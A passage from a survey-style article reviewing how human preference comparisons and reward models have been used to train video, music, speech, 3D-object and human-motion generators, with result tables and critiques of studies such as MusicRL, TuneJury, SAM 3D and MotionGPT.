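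| | Share of human choices |
|---|---|
| LTX-2 trained with VA-Judger | 62.3% |
| LTX-2 trained with OmniNFT's reward | 27.6% |
| Original LTX-2 | 10.1% |

Choosing at random among the three models would give each a 33% share. Under the Plackett–Luce model, these shares correspond to a win rate of about 69% against OmniNFT's version and 86% against the original. This is one of the clearest results from human evaluation of preference training, and it required far fewer comparisons than VideoReward did.

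The automatic scores mostly agree. The model trained with VA-Judger ranked first on 17 of the 20 scores, and its motion score rose from 0.70 to 1.18. When the judge was the same language model before it had learned from any comparisons, training lowered the motion score to 0.64. The preference data therefore seem to account for much of the gain, although the human test did not include the model trained with that judge.

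One automatic score, the mismatch in timing between picture and sound, worsened from 0.43 to 0.59, while OmniNFT, which trained on that measure directly, reduced it to 0.23. The measure predicted people's overall choices barely better than chance, so viewers may not have noticed the change. The human test asked only for an overall choice, so it cannot show whether speech and lip movements actually became less synchronized.

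### What improved most and least

In video, preference training has most reliably improved appearance and motion. Viewers can judge both within seconds and without checking a list of requirements, which probably makes their comparisons more consistent and the reward models more accurate.

Results for prompt match have varied much more. It improved modestly for Xue and colleagues and strongly for Seedream and Seedance, whose reward models had explicit instructions to check it. It got worse whenever the reward left it out. Developers who care about prompt match should train a separate reward model for it and test that model's accuracy before using it.

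Some kinds of prompt match remain difficult even then. Wu, Gao and colleagues also report automatic GenEval scores before and after preference training.

| | Seedream 3.0 before | Seedream 3.0 after | FLUX before | FLUX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Position | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Colours on the right objects | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

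After training, Seedream was much better at counting, but it still put objects in the wrong position in almost half of cases, and FLUX did so in about 70%. Requests such as "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" are therefore among those that preference training has helped least, although a non-expert can check the result at a glance.

There is even less evidence of progress in making events physically plausible. Wu and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of image generation, conclude that current models are good at appearance but still struggle with spatial reasoning, cause and effect, and consistency over long sequences. None of the human tests described here measured these abilities separately. The clips in the VideoReward data also last at most six seconds, so annotators could not penalize a character whose face changes after a minute.

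## Results for music and speech

Human comparisons have clearly improved at least one music generator, Google DeepMind's MusicRL. Listeners preferred it to the model it started from, even when the training used only ordinary users' choices. Developers of newer song generators also collect human judgments, but they have mostly measured the gains with automatic scores. In speech, several projects meant to match human preferences trained their generators on automatic measures, such as how many words a speech recognizer gets wrong.

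### MusicRL and its 300,000 user choices

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) started with MusicLM, an autoregressive model that turns a text description into a 30-second clip. They put MusicLM on a public website, where each prompt produced two 20-second clips and users could award a trophy to the one they liked better. The site gave no instructions about what to listen for, because the researchers wanted to capture users' overall taste. They kept only the choices of users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 comparisons.

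A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 285,000 of these choices predicted 60% of the other 15,000. It had to start from MusicLM's network because a reward model trained from scratch did no better than chance. Team members who judged 156 of the pairs also matched the users' choices 60% of the time. Agreement in the early text projects was 73% to 77%.

The researchers used two other rewards. One measures how closely a clip matches its prompt, and the other predicts sound quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The quality predictor was trained on human ratings, with three raters scoring each clip for sound quality alone, although the paper calls both rewards automatic.

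They then trained three versions of MusicLM by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Raters with more than six years' experience listening to varied music scored each version's clips from 1 to 5, considering prompt match, sound quality and overall appeal. The test covered 101 prompts, with three raters for each comparison.

| Version | Reward | Win rate against MusicLM, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
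| MusicRL-R | Prompt match and sound quality | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | User choices | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | Prompt match and sound quality, then user choices | 87% |

Leaving out ties makes these win rates look higher. MusicRL-R won 65% of its comparisons with MusicLM, tied 22% and lost 13%, so its win rate is 76% if a tie counts as half a win.

When raters compared MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U directly, they found them about equally good, although the results in the table seem to favour the automatic rewards over user choices. Both averaged 3.54 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for MusicLM and 3.82 for the combined version. The combined version beat MusicRL-R 66% of the time and MusicRL-U 62% of the time, so user choices added something that the two automatic rewards did not capture.

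Training on all three rewards at once worked less well than adding the user choices at the end. The researchers suggest that the model began to over-optimize the user reward within 2,000 steps, while the other two rewards needed about 10,000 steps to take effect. They therefore trained the combined version on user choices for only 1,000 steps.

The model learned from choices made by ordinary users, and its results appealed to the more experienced listeners who judged them. Cideron and colleagues did not test whether the users themselves heard an improvement.

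### What the users responded to

Sound quality and prompt match explain only a small part of the users' choices. Users chose the clip with the higher prompt-match score 51.6% of the time and the clip with the higher quality score 53.3% of the time. Removing the prompt from the reward model's input hardly changed the model's accuracy.

Shortening the audio to between 3 and 5 seconds lowered accuracy from 60% to 56%. A few seconds are enough to hear hiss or distortion, so users were probably also responding to things that take longer to develop, such as a melody.

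The figure for prompt match could be low even if listeners care about getting what they asked for, because both clips came from the same model and prompt and often matched the prompt about equally well. Someone who asks for a tango and gets two tangos has to choose on other grounds. The two automatic scores are also imperfect measures.

A reward model trained on user choices learns little about following prompts. Training on these choices lowered the prompt-match score slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55, and too much of this training could lower it drastically. As with video, prompt match needs a separate reward.

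### How a 60% predictor can improve a generator

A reward model that is wrong about 40% of single choices is more useful for training than its error rate suggests, because much of that error comes from differences between listeners. If two people agree 60% of the time, the earlier formula for estimating a rater's accuracy implies that each sides with the majority about 72% of the time. Even a perfect model of majority taste would then predict only about 72% of single choices. A model that predicts 60% of them picks the majority's favourite about 72% of the time, as often as one person does. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 156 comparisons, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 60% and 80%.

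A weak preference can have a large effect in reinforcement learning if it is consistent, because training averages over many clips. Listeners chose the higher-quality clip only 53.3% of the time, which is little help in predicting one person's choice. But across 285,000 comparisons the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, so a reward model can learn that listeners favour better sound, and training can then apply that preference to every clip. In MusicRL-U, the average quality score rose from 3.5 to about 4, although the score was not part of the reward.

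Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. During training on user choices, the average predicted score rose from −1.5 to over 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a system with a 3-point lead should win 95% of comparisons, but MusicRL-U won 74%, which corresponds to a lead of about 1 point. This comparison is inexact because the researchers tested a copy from step 2,000 and the raters were not the original users. Still, part of the predicted gain was probably over-optimization. A weak reward model can therefore be useful for a short training run if people listen to the results and decide when to stop. Cideron and colleagues chose each final version partly by listening.

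### Song generators in 2026

Newer models produce whole songs with vocals, and their developers ask listeners more specific questions than MusicLM's developers did on its website. In *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an Alibaba diffusion model that generates songs of up to five minutes. They collected separate human preferences for musicality, lyric accuracy and prompt match, using prompts chosen for each quality, and trained a reward model for each.

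WanSong was trained with DPO to improve a song's overall structure, and then with ReFL, which adjusts only the late denoising steps, to improve fine detail.

The report doesn't say whether the annotators were musicians, and it doesn't test WanSong without the preference stage. Its comparisons with rival systems also depend heavily on the scorer. The public scorer SongEval rates WanSong's musicality at 4.55 and that of the commercial generator Suno V5 at 4.56. Alibaba's own musicality scorer, trained on 80,000 human-annotated songs, gives WanSong 5.49 and Suno V5 4.18. Chen and colleagues doubt that the public scorers generalize well, because those scorers were trained on far fewer songs. But Alibaba's scorer may reflect the same annotation standards as the rewards used to train WanSong, which would favour WanSong.

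Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, compare their model before and after preference training. They used about 500 prompts, made four combinations of description and lyrics for each, and generated four songs per combination. Music experts ranked the four songs by musicality, melody and harmony, vocals, sound quality and how well they followed the request. The researchers then paired the two songs furthest apart in preference for DPO, which gave about 2,000 pairs. The dataset is small, but playing all 8,000 songs once would take about 400 hours if they averaged three minutes each.

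All the scores below are automatic. Suno V5.5, another commercial generator, shows how large the gains are compared with the differences between leading systems.

| | StepAudio before DPO | StepAudio after DPO | Suno V5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicality (SongBench) | 5.64 | 5.75 | 5.59 |
| Enjoyment (AudioBox) | 7.63 | 7.71 | 7.56 |
| Production quality (AudioBox) | 8.27 | 8.39 | 8.30 |
| Prompt match (MuQ-MuLan) | 0.416 | 0.447 | 0.444 |

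DPO improved every score. The gains were small, but they moved StepAudio from behind Suno V5.5 to ahead of it on production quality, and from well behind to about level on prompt match. No listeners compared StepAudio before and after DPO, so it is unclear whether people would notice the gains. In a public blind test by Artificial Analysis, the finished model ranked fourth among systems that generate songs with vocals. That result reflects the whole system, including its training on more than 100 million songs.

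Songs matched their prompts better after StepAudio's training, but slightly worse after MusicLM was trained on its users' preferences. A likely reason is that StepAudio's experts were instructed to consider how well each song followed the request.

### Optimizing a public music score

In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an open reward model for music on 17,554 human-labelled pairs. About 71% of these came from *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2024), in which 2,500 people made 15,000 comparisons of music from 12 generators. Crowd workers labelled these pairs and another 11% of the total, and visitors to a music-comparison website labelled 3%. The other 14% came from ratings by professional musicians, which the researchers turned into pairs when the average scores differed by at least half a point.

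TuneJury correctly predicted 70.9% of new choices, excluding ties. Its accuracy was close to chance when the two clips' scores were nearly equal and about 97% when they were furthest apart. Like other weak predictors, it was much better at comparing whole systems than individual clips. On new clips from the two crowd-worker datasets, its ranking of the generators correlated with the human ranking at 0.98 and 0.96.

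A model seems able to learn much of what musicians value from ordinary listeners' choices, at least when the difference in quality is large. A version trained without any of the musicians' ratings still predicted 81.5% of their preferences, compared with 90.8% when the training included them. In a separate check, two of the researchers agreed with each other on 26 of 30 pairs but matched website visitors' votes on 19 and 21. Specialists may share tastes that the public doesn't, although 30 pairs are too few to be sure.

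Kim and colleagues then tested the effects of optimizing generated music for a higher TuneJury score. For two generators, TangoFlux and SAO-small, they left the network unchanged and used the derivatives of the score to adjust the random noise that each clip started from. They fine-tuned a third, FluxAudio-S, on the 90 highest-scoring clips out of 900 generated. Distance from real music is an automatic measure based on 706 recorded tracks, and lower is better.

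| | TuneJury score | Distance from real music | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
| SAO-small | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 |
| FluxAudio-S, strongest fine-tuning | −0.26 → 0.15 | 1.76 → 2.43 | 0.092 → 0.116 |

Raising the TuneJury score improved TangoFlux on both other measures but moved SAO-small away from real music. TangoFlux started with a low score and far from real music, so almost anything that removed its obvious faults would have improved both. SAO-small started much closer to real music, where flaws in the score mattered more. FluxAudio-S also moved away from real music, though it followed prompts better. Repeated rounds of gentler fine-tuning eventually lowered even its TuneJury score below its starting value.

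A gap in TuneJury's training data may contribute to this. Only one of its four sources includes real recordings, and crowd workers in that source preferred them to generated music just 59% of the time. In another dataset, people rated real music above the output of four generators, but TuneJury ranked real music third of the five. Training a generator to raise this score therefore gives it little push toward sounding like a real recording. Kim and colleagues tested all these changes with automatic measures only, so listeners might judge them differently.

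Reward models for music also go out of date. TuneJury's accuracy fell to about 54% on votes from February and March 2026, when newer generators had entered the public comparisons. The researchers recovered about five percentage points by adding a fixed correction to each new generator's scores, estimated from about 100 new votes. This takes much less effort than collecting a new training set, but it corrects only scores that are generally too high or too low for a generator, so it can't help choose between two songs by the same generator.

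### Speech generators trained without listeners' comparisons

Work on speech began with constructed pairs. In *SpeechAlign*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated the audio tokens of real recordings as the preferred outputs and tokens generated by the model as the rejected ones. They trained on these pairs, generated new speech with the improved model and repeated the process. The generated speech improved in both listening tests and automatic measures. The method learns from recordings, much as DITTO learned from a user's own emails, and assumes that people prefer real speech, although the paper's title refers to human preferences.

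*Enhancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Human Feedback* (2024) used a different approach, UNO. According to Wang and Sun (2026), in *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward*, UNO learns from unpaired judgments and allows for uncertainty in the annotations.

Other projects replaced the human judge with software. In *Align-SLM* (2024), a speech recognizer transcribed spoken continuations of a recording and a language model judged the text. Human evaluators found the trained model's continuations more meaningful than the original model's, and even more meaningful than the real ones, which came from audiobooks and may have needed more context to make sense. But transcripts leave out tone of voice, such as flatness or impatience, and people's preferences can change when they hear the same words instead of reading them.

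The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) also presents its reinforcement learning as a way to match human preferences. The three rewards are based on a speech recognizer's word errors, similarity to the intended speaker's voice, and an automatic estimate of sound quality.

Unlike a listener's overall choice, an automatic reward can locate a fault. Wang and Sun base their reward on which part of the audio a speech recognizer attends to as it processes each word. Attention spread over a long stretch suggests a slurred word, and attention that stops or moves backwards suggests a stutter. The reward uses no human labels, but training with it reduced recognition errors and raised listeners' ratings of naturalness.

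In *M5-TTS*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace recognition errors to individual characters and add rewards for speaker similarity and well-placed pauses. This training lowered the error rate from 1.70% to 1.37% in Chinese and from 3.60% to 2.91% in English.

The researchers used human comparisons only for evaluating M5-TTS. Their reward model, VoiceJudge, learned from about 100,000 pairs labelled by people, though the paper doesn't describe the labellers' expertise. VoiceJudge preferred M5-TTS to a rival small model in 84.9% of 311 pairs, and in 86.5% when the researchers reversed the order of the clips. This is a more independent measure than recognition errors, which M5-TTS was trained to reduce. But the test used no human listeners and didn't compare M5-TTS with its version from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning improved naturalness.

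### Speech judges trained on listeners' choices

Much of the recent work with human comparisons has aimed to build better models for evaluating speech. For *SpeechJudge*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected human judgments of naturalness for 99,000 pairs of clips from several speech generators, covering different styles and languages. They trained a reward model on this data and propose using it to train generators. Naturalness suits non-expert raters because any fluent speaker can hear when a sentence sounds wrong. Later evaluation models include *UniSRM* (2026), which assesses several qualities of speech and gives reasons, and *SpeechCritic* (2026), which is trained on limited human preferences and aims to diagnose faults.

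*REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a judge model attend more closely to the audio. Two audio models compare a pair of clips and list details, such as a misplaced pause, with their positions in the recording. A third model queries them when their outputs conflict and writes a final report. The researchers kept 11,947 Chinese pairs from the SpeechJudge data where the report's verdict matched the human label, and trained a single model, REAL-Judge, to produce such reports.

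The researchers tested it on 400 pairs with fairly clear differences, taken from SpeechJudge's evaluation data, and on 207 subtler pairs from four strong generators. Ten annotators judged each of the subtler pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which at least seven agreed.

| | Clear differences | Subtle differences |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (MiMo-Audio) | 68.4% | 54.0% |
| SpeechJudge | 83.0% | 58.5% |
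| UniSRM | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| REAL-Judge | 84.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 79.8% | 67.6% |

Training on human comparisons helped most with clear faults. On subtle differences, two general-purpose models did slightly better than REAL-Judge, although a two-point margin is weak evidence with only 207 pairs. Discarding the pairs on which the software disagreed with people may have lowered REAL-Judge's score, because this probably removed many of the subtle examples it needed. REAL-Judge ranked the four generators in the same order as the annotators, but its estimates of two of their win rates were off by more than 13 percentage points.

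Song and colleagues also tried choosing the clip with fewer recognition errors. This matched people's choices on only 18.8% of the clear pairs and 6.8% of the subtle ones. Figures so far below 50% probably mean that the test counted ties as wrong, not that people prefer mistakes. Recognizers got just 1.3% of characters wrong in the subtle set, so most pairs would have had equal error counts. The results also suggest why recognition errors become a poor reward for a strong generator. When every clip in a group is free of errors, all of them receive the same reward and GRPO gets no training signal, even if some clips sound wooden.

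REAL-Judge has not yet been used to train a speech generator. Recognition errors are a sensible first reward for a team working on a new voice because they are easy to measure and catch skipped or garbled words. Once these errors are rare, the team could train one copy of the generator further on recognition errors and another on fluent speakers' choices, then have new listeners compare speech from the two copies.

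## Results for 3D objects and human movement

For 3D objects, training examples that match real photographs now come largely from people choosing among candidate shapes rather than building them. Non-expert raters picked most of the shapes used to train Meta's SAM 3D, which turns an object in a photograph into a 3D model. Artists built shapes for only a small share of the cases in which every candidate was bad. The evidence for human movement is thinner. One small test with human judges compared a generator with and without training on human comparisons, and other projects that aim to match human preferences used pairs labelled by software.

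### Choosing shapes instead of building them

A 3D object is usually a *mesh*, a surface made of many small flat faces. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) report in *SAM 3D* that the artists who built their test set needed up to five minutes for a simple object and more than five hours for some difficult ones. Generalist annotators can't build meshes, but those who worked on the project took about 80 seconds on average to choose the best of 6 to 10 candidates.

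The annotator sees two candidates at a time. Both rotate automatically to show faults such as a chair with no back, and the annotator can also turn them by hand or zoom in. The annotator answers "left", "right" or "equal quality". A new candidate replaces the loser, or one of the two at random after a tie, until every candidate has appeared. Eight candidates take seven comparisons, or roughly 11 seconds each. The annotator then grades the winner against a set standard and rejects it if it falls short.

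These choices feed a loop:

1. An annotator outlines an object in a photograph, or the team takes an outline from an existing dataset.
2. Several sources propose shapes. One searches a library of 3D objects, and others generate a shape from a description or from the photograph. The latest version of SAM 3D also contributes.
3. An annotator picks the best candidate and accepts or rejects it.
4. An annotator moves, turns and scales each accepted shape until it fits the scene, which takes another 150 seconds on average.
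5. The developers fine-tune SAM 3D on the accepted shapes. They then train it with the flow-model form of DPO, using accepted shapes as the preferred outputs and the candidates they beat as the rejected ones.
6. The improved model supplies candidates for the next round, and the developers can raise the standard for acceptance.

At first SAM 3D produced few acceptable shapes, so the other sources supplied most of the candidates. Its best version eventually produced about 80% of the annotated data.

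The published algorithm pairs the winner with every other candidate, including those it was never directly compared with, which assumes that preferences are transitive. It also makes no exception for ties, so some "rejected" shapes may be as good as the winner. Two annotators agreed on less than 75% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreements mostly to candidates that were nearly alike or had different faults.

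Over the whole project, the loop produced 3.14 million usable shapes, about 100,000 textures and more than 7 million pairwise comparisons. The final DPO run for shapes used only about 44,000 pairs, less than 1% of the number collected, partly because the developers left out rejected shapes from other generators, since SAM 3D was unlikely to make the same mistakes. Fine-tuning used about 600,000 meshes, so the comparisons were used mainly to choose examples for the model to imitate.

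### What each training stage added

The team measured progress on 1,000 shapes that professional artists had built to match real photographs. For each object, the computer scales the generated shape and the artist's shape to the same range, from −1 to 1, lines them up and samples a million points from each. Precision is the share of generated points that lie within 0.01 of the artist's shape. Recall is the share of the artist's points that lie within 0.01 of the generated one. The score combines them:

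F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 30% and a recall of 20% give an F1 of 0.24. The table also gives the Chamfer distance, which measures how far points on each shape are from the other shape.

| Training so far | F1 (higher is better) | Chamfer distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects on their own | 0.1349 | 0.1036 |
| + synthetic objects pasted into photographs | 0.1705 | 0.0760 |
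| + imitation of meshes that annotators chose | 0.2027 | 0.0578 |
| + DPO | 0.2156 | 0.0498 |
| + imitation of artists' meshes | 0.2331 | 0.0445 |
| + a last DPO stage | 0.2344 | 0.0400 |

Imitating the chosen meshes raised F1 by 0.0322, the largest gain of the four stages that used human work on real photographs. The last DPO stage raised F1 by only 0.0013 but reduced the Chamfer distance by 10%. This stage may have removed obvious faults, such as a loose fragment floating beside a chair, which hardly changes F1 but adds a lot to the distance. Chen and colleagues do report that DPO eliminated unwanted outputs that remained after training on the artists' meshes. The overlap in volume fell slightly, from 0.2337 to 0.2311.

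These gains don't measure how much each kind of data contributes on its own, because every stage starts from the model the earlier stages produced. The last DPO stage had fewer faults to correct than if it had come first. The DPO rows also leave out much of what the comparisons contributed, because annotators chose the meshes by comparing candidates.

An appendix reports results with one kind of data removed at a time. Without the meshes that annotators chose, F1 fell from 0.2344 to 0.2211, a drop equal to about a fifth of the total gain over the model trained only on synthetic objects. In the stage table, by contrast, imitating those meshes accounts for half of the gain. The artists' meshes evidently provide much of the same benefit when the chosen ones are missing, but the test may favour the artists' meshes because artists built its shapes by a similar process.

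The appendix's other two results, an F1 of 0.2027 without artists' meshes and 0.2156 without DPO on the annotators' pairs, add nothing to the stage table. Both sets of scores match rows of that table exactly on all four measures, so they probably come from the same intermediate models and not from separate experiments. The scores listed for the model without DPO are the same as those of a model that had just completed DPO.

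The texture results are a cleaner test of DPO, because people compared each version of the model directly with the one before. They preferred textures made after fine-tuning on chosen examples to those made before it 66.9% of the time, and textures made after DPO on about 73,000 pairs to the fine-tuned ones 66.4% of the time. The paper doesn't say how it counted ties, but the result is good evidence that the model learned something from rejected outputs that it had not learned by imitating chosen ones.

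People also preferred SAM 3D's objects to those of earlier systems by at least five to one on real photographs. Much of that lead probably comes from training on cluttered scenes, which the earlier systems lacked, so it is weak evidence of what preference training contributed. SAM 3D predicts objects one at a time and is not trained on how they touch or support each other, so a cup and a table can each look right but overlap.

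### When no candidate is good enough

Annotators can reject every candidate but can't repair one, so their choices provide no examples of the objects the model handles worst. The team sent a small share of these cases to professional artists. Because each mesh was expensive, the team sorted the failures by cause, such as complicated geometry, hidden parts, transparency or small size, and removed near-duplicates. Fine-tuning on the artists' meshes helped suppress floating fragments, missing bottoms and lost symmetry.

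Some failures only need more attempts. If each candidate is acceptable with probability q, at least one of n candidates is acceptable with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 4%, that is 8% for two candidates, 28% for eight and 87% for 50. But comparing 50 shapes at the usual pace would take an annotator more than nine minutes, and people choose more erratically when they have too many options.

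Chen and colleagues therefore generated 50 candidates from different starting noise, used an automatic judge to pick the best in a tournament, and showed annotators only that one. Annotators accepted a shape for 86.8% of a set of objects that had originally failed. However, these objects had failed with only two candidates, so many may not have been especially hard. The rate would probably be lower for objects that had failed with eight. Food benefited most, rising from 4% of the original annotated examples to 36%.

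SAM 3D itself was the judge for about 80% of the recovered data, using scores implied by its own probabilities after DPO. These scores agreed with human choices about 65% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a general vision-language model. A judge this weak is still useful for a first pass because it only has to include one acceptable shape in the group that people see.

Adding the recovered shapes to the fine-tuning data raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.41 on a held-out set of difficult objects and from 0.30 to 0.32 on kitchen scenes, but left it at 0.26 on the artists' test set. Using more candidates recovered many examples but improved the model only slightly. Artists are still needed for objects that the model almost never gets right.

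### Reward models for text-to-3D

Most other preference work in 3D has concerned generators that start from a written description. In *DreamReward*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, Reward3D, on human preferences about 3D objects, then used it to tune a diffusion model that draws an object from several viewpoints.

*DreamDPO* (2025) uses an existing reward model or a large multimodal model, instead of people, to rank new pairs. It refines one 3D object at a time. It compares two noisy versions of a picture of the object, then adjusts the object towards the preferred version and away from the rejected one. If their scores differ by less than 0.001, which may be only noise, it adjusts the object only towards the preferred version.

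*Preference Score Distillation* (2026) also uses reward models trained on flat images to guide 3D generation. In its user study, people preferred the results to those of DreamReward, DreamDPO and MVDream, an earlier text-to-3D method. But automatic scores didn't always match visible quality, and the paper suggests that exploitation of the reward was the cause. This risk is hard to avoid when the reward model scores only flat images, because a head with a face on both sides can look excellent from the front and from the back.

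### Human movement from 3,528 pairs

Recording movement for training usually requires a motion-capture system and people who know how to run it. Judging movement is much easier, and in 2017 simulated robots learned to do a backflip from such judgments. *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of training to MotionGPT, an autoregressive model that turns a text description into an animated human figure.

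Six computer science graduate students reviewed 3,528 pairs of movements, each pair generated from one prompt with different seeds. They chose the movement that matched the prompt better and said how much better it was. They skipped 1,312 pairs (37%), typically because neither movement was realistic, which left 2,216.

The students agreed on 42 of 50 pairs (84%), which is high for preference data, but they weren't typical non-expert raters. Sheng and colleagues found it important to recruit people who had already worked with generative models, because similar experience made raters agree more.

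The researchers compared DPO with reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. Prompt match is the share of movements for which an automatic matching system ranks the right description first. Variety is the average difference between movements generated for the same prompt.

| | Prompt match | Variety | Distance from real movement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MotionGPT | 40.5% | 3.50 | 0.178 |
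| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 3.20 | 0.217 |
| DPO | 42.6% | 2.52 | 0.219 |
| Real recordings | 49.4% | – | 0.002 |

DPO improved the match between movements and prompts the most, but it reduced variety by 28%. Preference training also reduces variety in images. Both methods moved the output further from real recordings. Sheng and colleagues argue that this distance is a poor measure of quality, because people preferred the movements made after DPO.

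In a small human test, two graduate students compared movements from the DPO-trained model with the original model's on 50 held-out prompts, with ties allowed. The DPO-trained model won more often on average at every level of randomness tested. The paper shows the win rates only in a chart, and judges from outside the laboratory might have chosen differently.

The reward model failed because it had too few comparisons. It memorized them, so its training loss fell to zero while its loss on new pairs rose. The generator then began producing very improbable movements that the reward model overrated, and it drifted uncontrollably from the reference model. With DPO, training only a small set of added parameters gave the 42.6% prompt match in the table, while training the whole network gave 39.4%, which is below the original model.

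More data made surprisingly little difference. A fifth of the comparisons, roughly 400 usable pairs, raised prompt match to 42.2%. Most of the improvement came from pairs that the students marked "better" or "much better". Adding the closer pairs improved prompt match slightly but made the movements less realistic. The benefit from clear preferences seems to conflict with the experiment in which a simulated walker learned little from the pairs on which a crowd agreed most. A likely explanation is that MotionGPT failed so often that many of the clear preferences were for a partly successful movement over a complete failure, and a model at that stage can still learn a lot from such pairs.

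### A larger motion model

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) trained a reward model, MotionCritic, on human comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, then used its scores to improve a generator. MotionCritic takes only the movement as input, not the user's description, so it can penalize an unnatural walk but not a natural walk generated when the user asked for a run.

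Tencent's *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025) describes a much larger project, a flow model with a billion parameters. The team trained it on more than 3,000 hours of movement, much of it reconstructed from ordinary videos, and then on 400 hours of higher-quality data. Annotators labelled 40,000 pairs of the fine-tuned model's outputs for prompt match and visual plausibility. The team kept the 9,228 pairs (23%) that had a clear winner and used them for DPO.

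Tencent then trained the model further with Flow-GRPO. One automatic reward measured how well the movement matched the prompt, and another penalized physical faults such as feet that slide along the ground. Automating the check for physical faults makes sense, because raters may overlook a sliding foot that a program can measure exactly.

In the final test, people rated movements generated from more than 2,000 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. HY-Motion averaged 3.24 for following instructions and 3.43 for quality, compared with 2.31 and 3.11 for the best of four earlier models. The HY-Motion report doesn't say what experience the annotators or the final raters had. It says DPO drastically improved the share of acceptable outputs but gives no figures for the model before and after that stage, so the lead over earlier models could come mostly from the additional data.

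### Motion pairs made by machine

Some work on "preferences" for movement uses no human comparisons in training. *MoDiPO* (2024) used two generators to produce several movements each for a description, ranked the movements with automatic scorers by how well they matched the description, and trained with DPO on pairs from this ranking. The paper describes the ranking as mimicking human preferences, but the scorers measure only the match between words and movement. A person might reject a kick that matches the description if the knee bends the wrong way.

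*SoPo* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes the preferred movements from existing datasets and the rejected ones from the generator being trained. For each description, the generator makes two or four movements, and a matching model called TMR picks the worst. If the worst scores above a threshold, the method treats none as rejected and trains only on the preferred movement. As in DITTO and Reg-DPO, the preferred movement is in effect a demonstration.

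This raised prompt match from 50.4% to 52.8% on an improved version of the motion generator MLD and cut the distance to real movement from 0.450 to 0.174. Online DPO reduced the distance only to 0.410. Real recordings score 51.1% for prompt match on this test, lower than the trained generator, but the generator's movements are unlikely to fit the descriptions better than the recordings do. Training against one matching model may have taught the generator to score well on the similar model used for grading.

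More than a third of the descriptions in Tan and colleagues' test set mention left or right, which motion generators often confuse. Human annotators checked 500 movements made for 100 of these descriptions and found that the trained model got left and right correct more often than the original. This test is useful because anyone can see the correct answer, but it doesn't show whether people would find the movements more natural.
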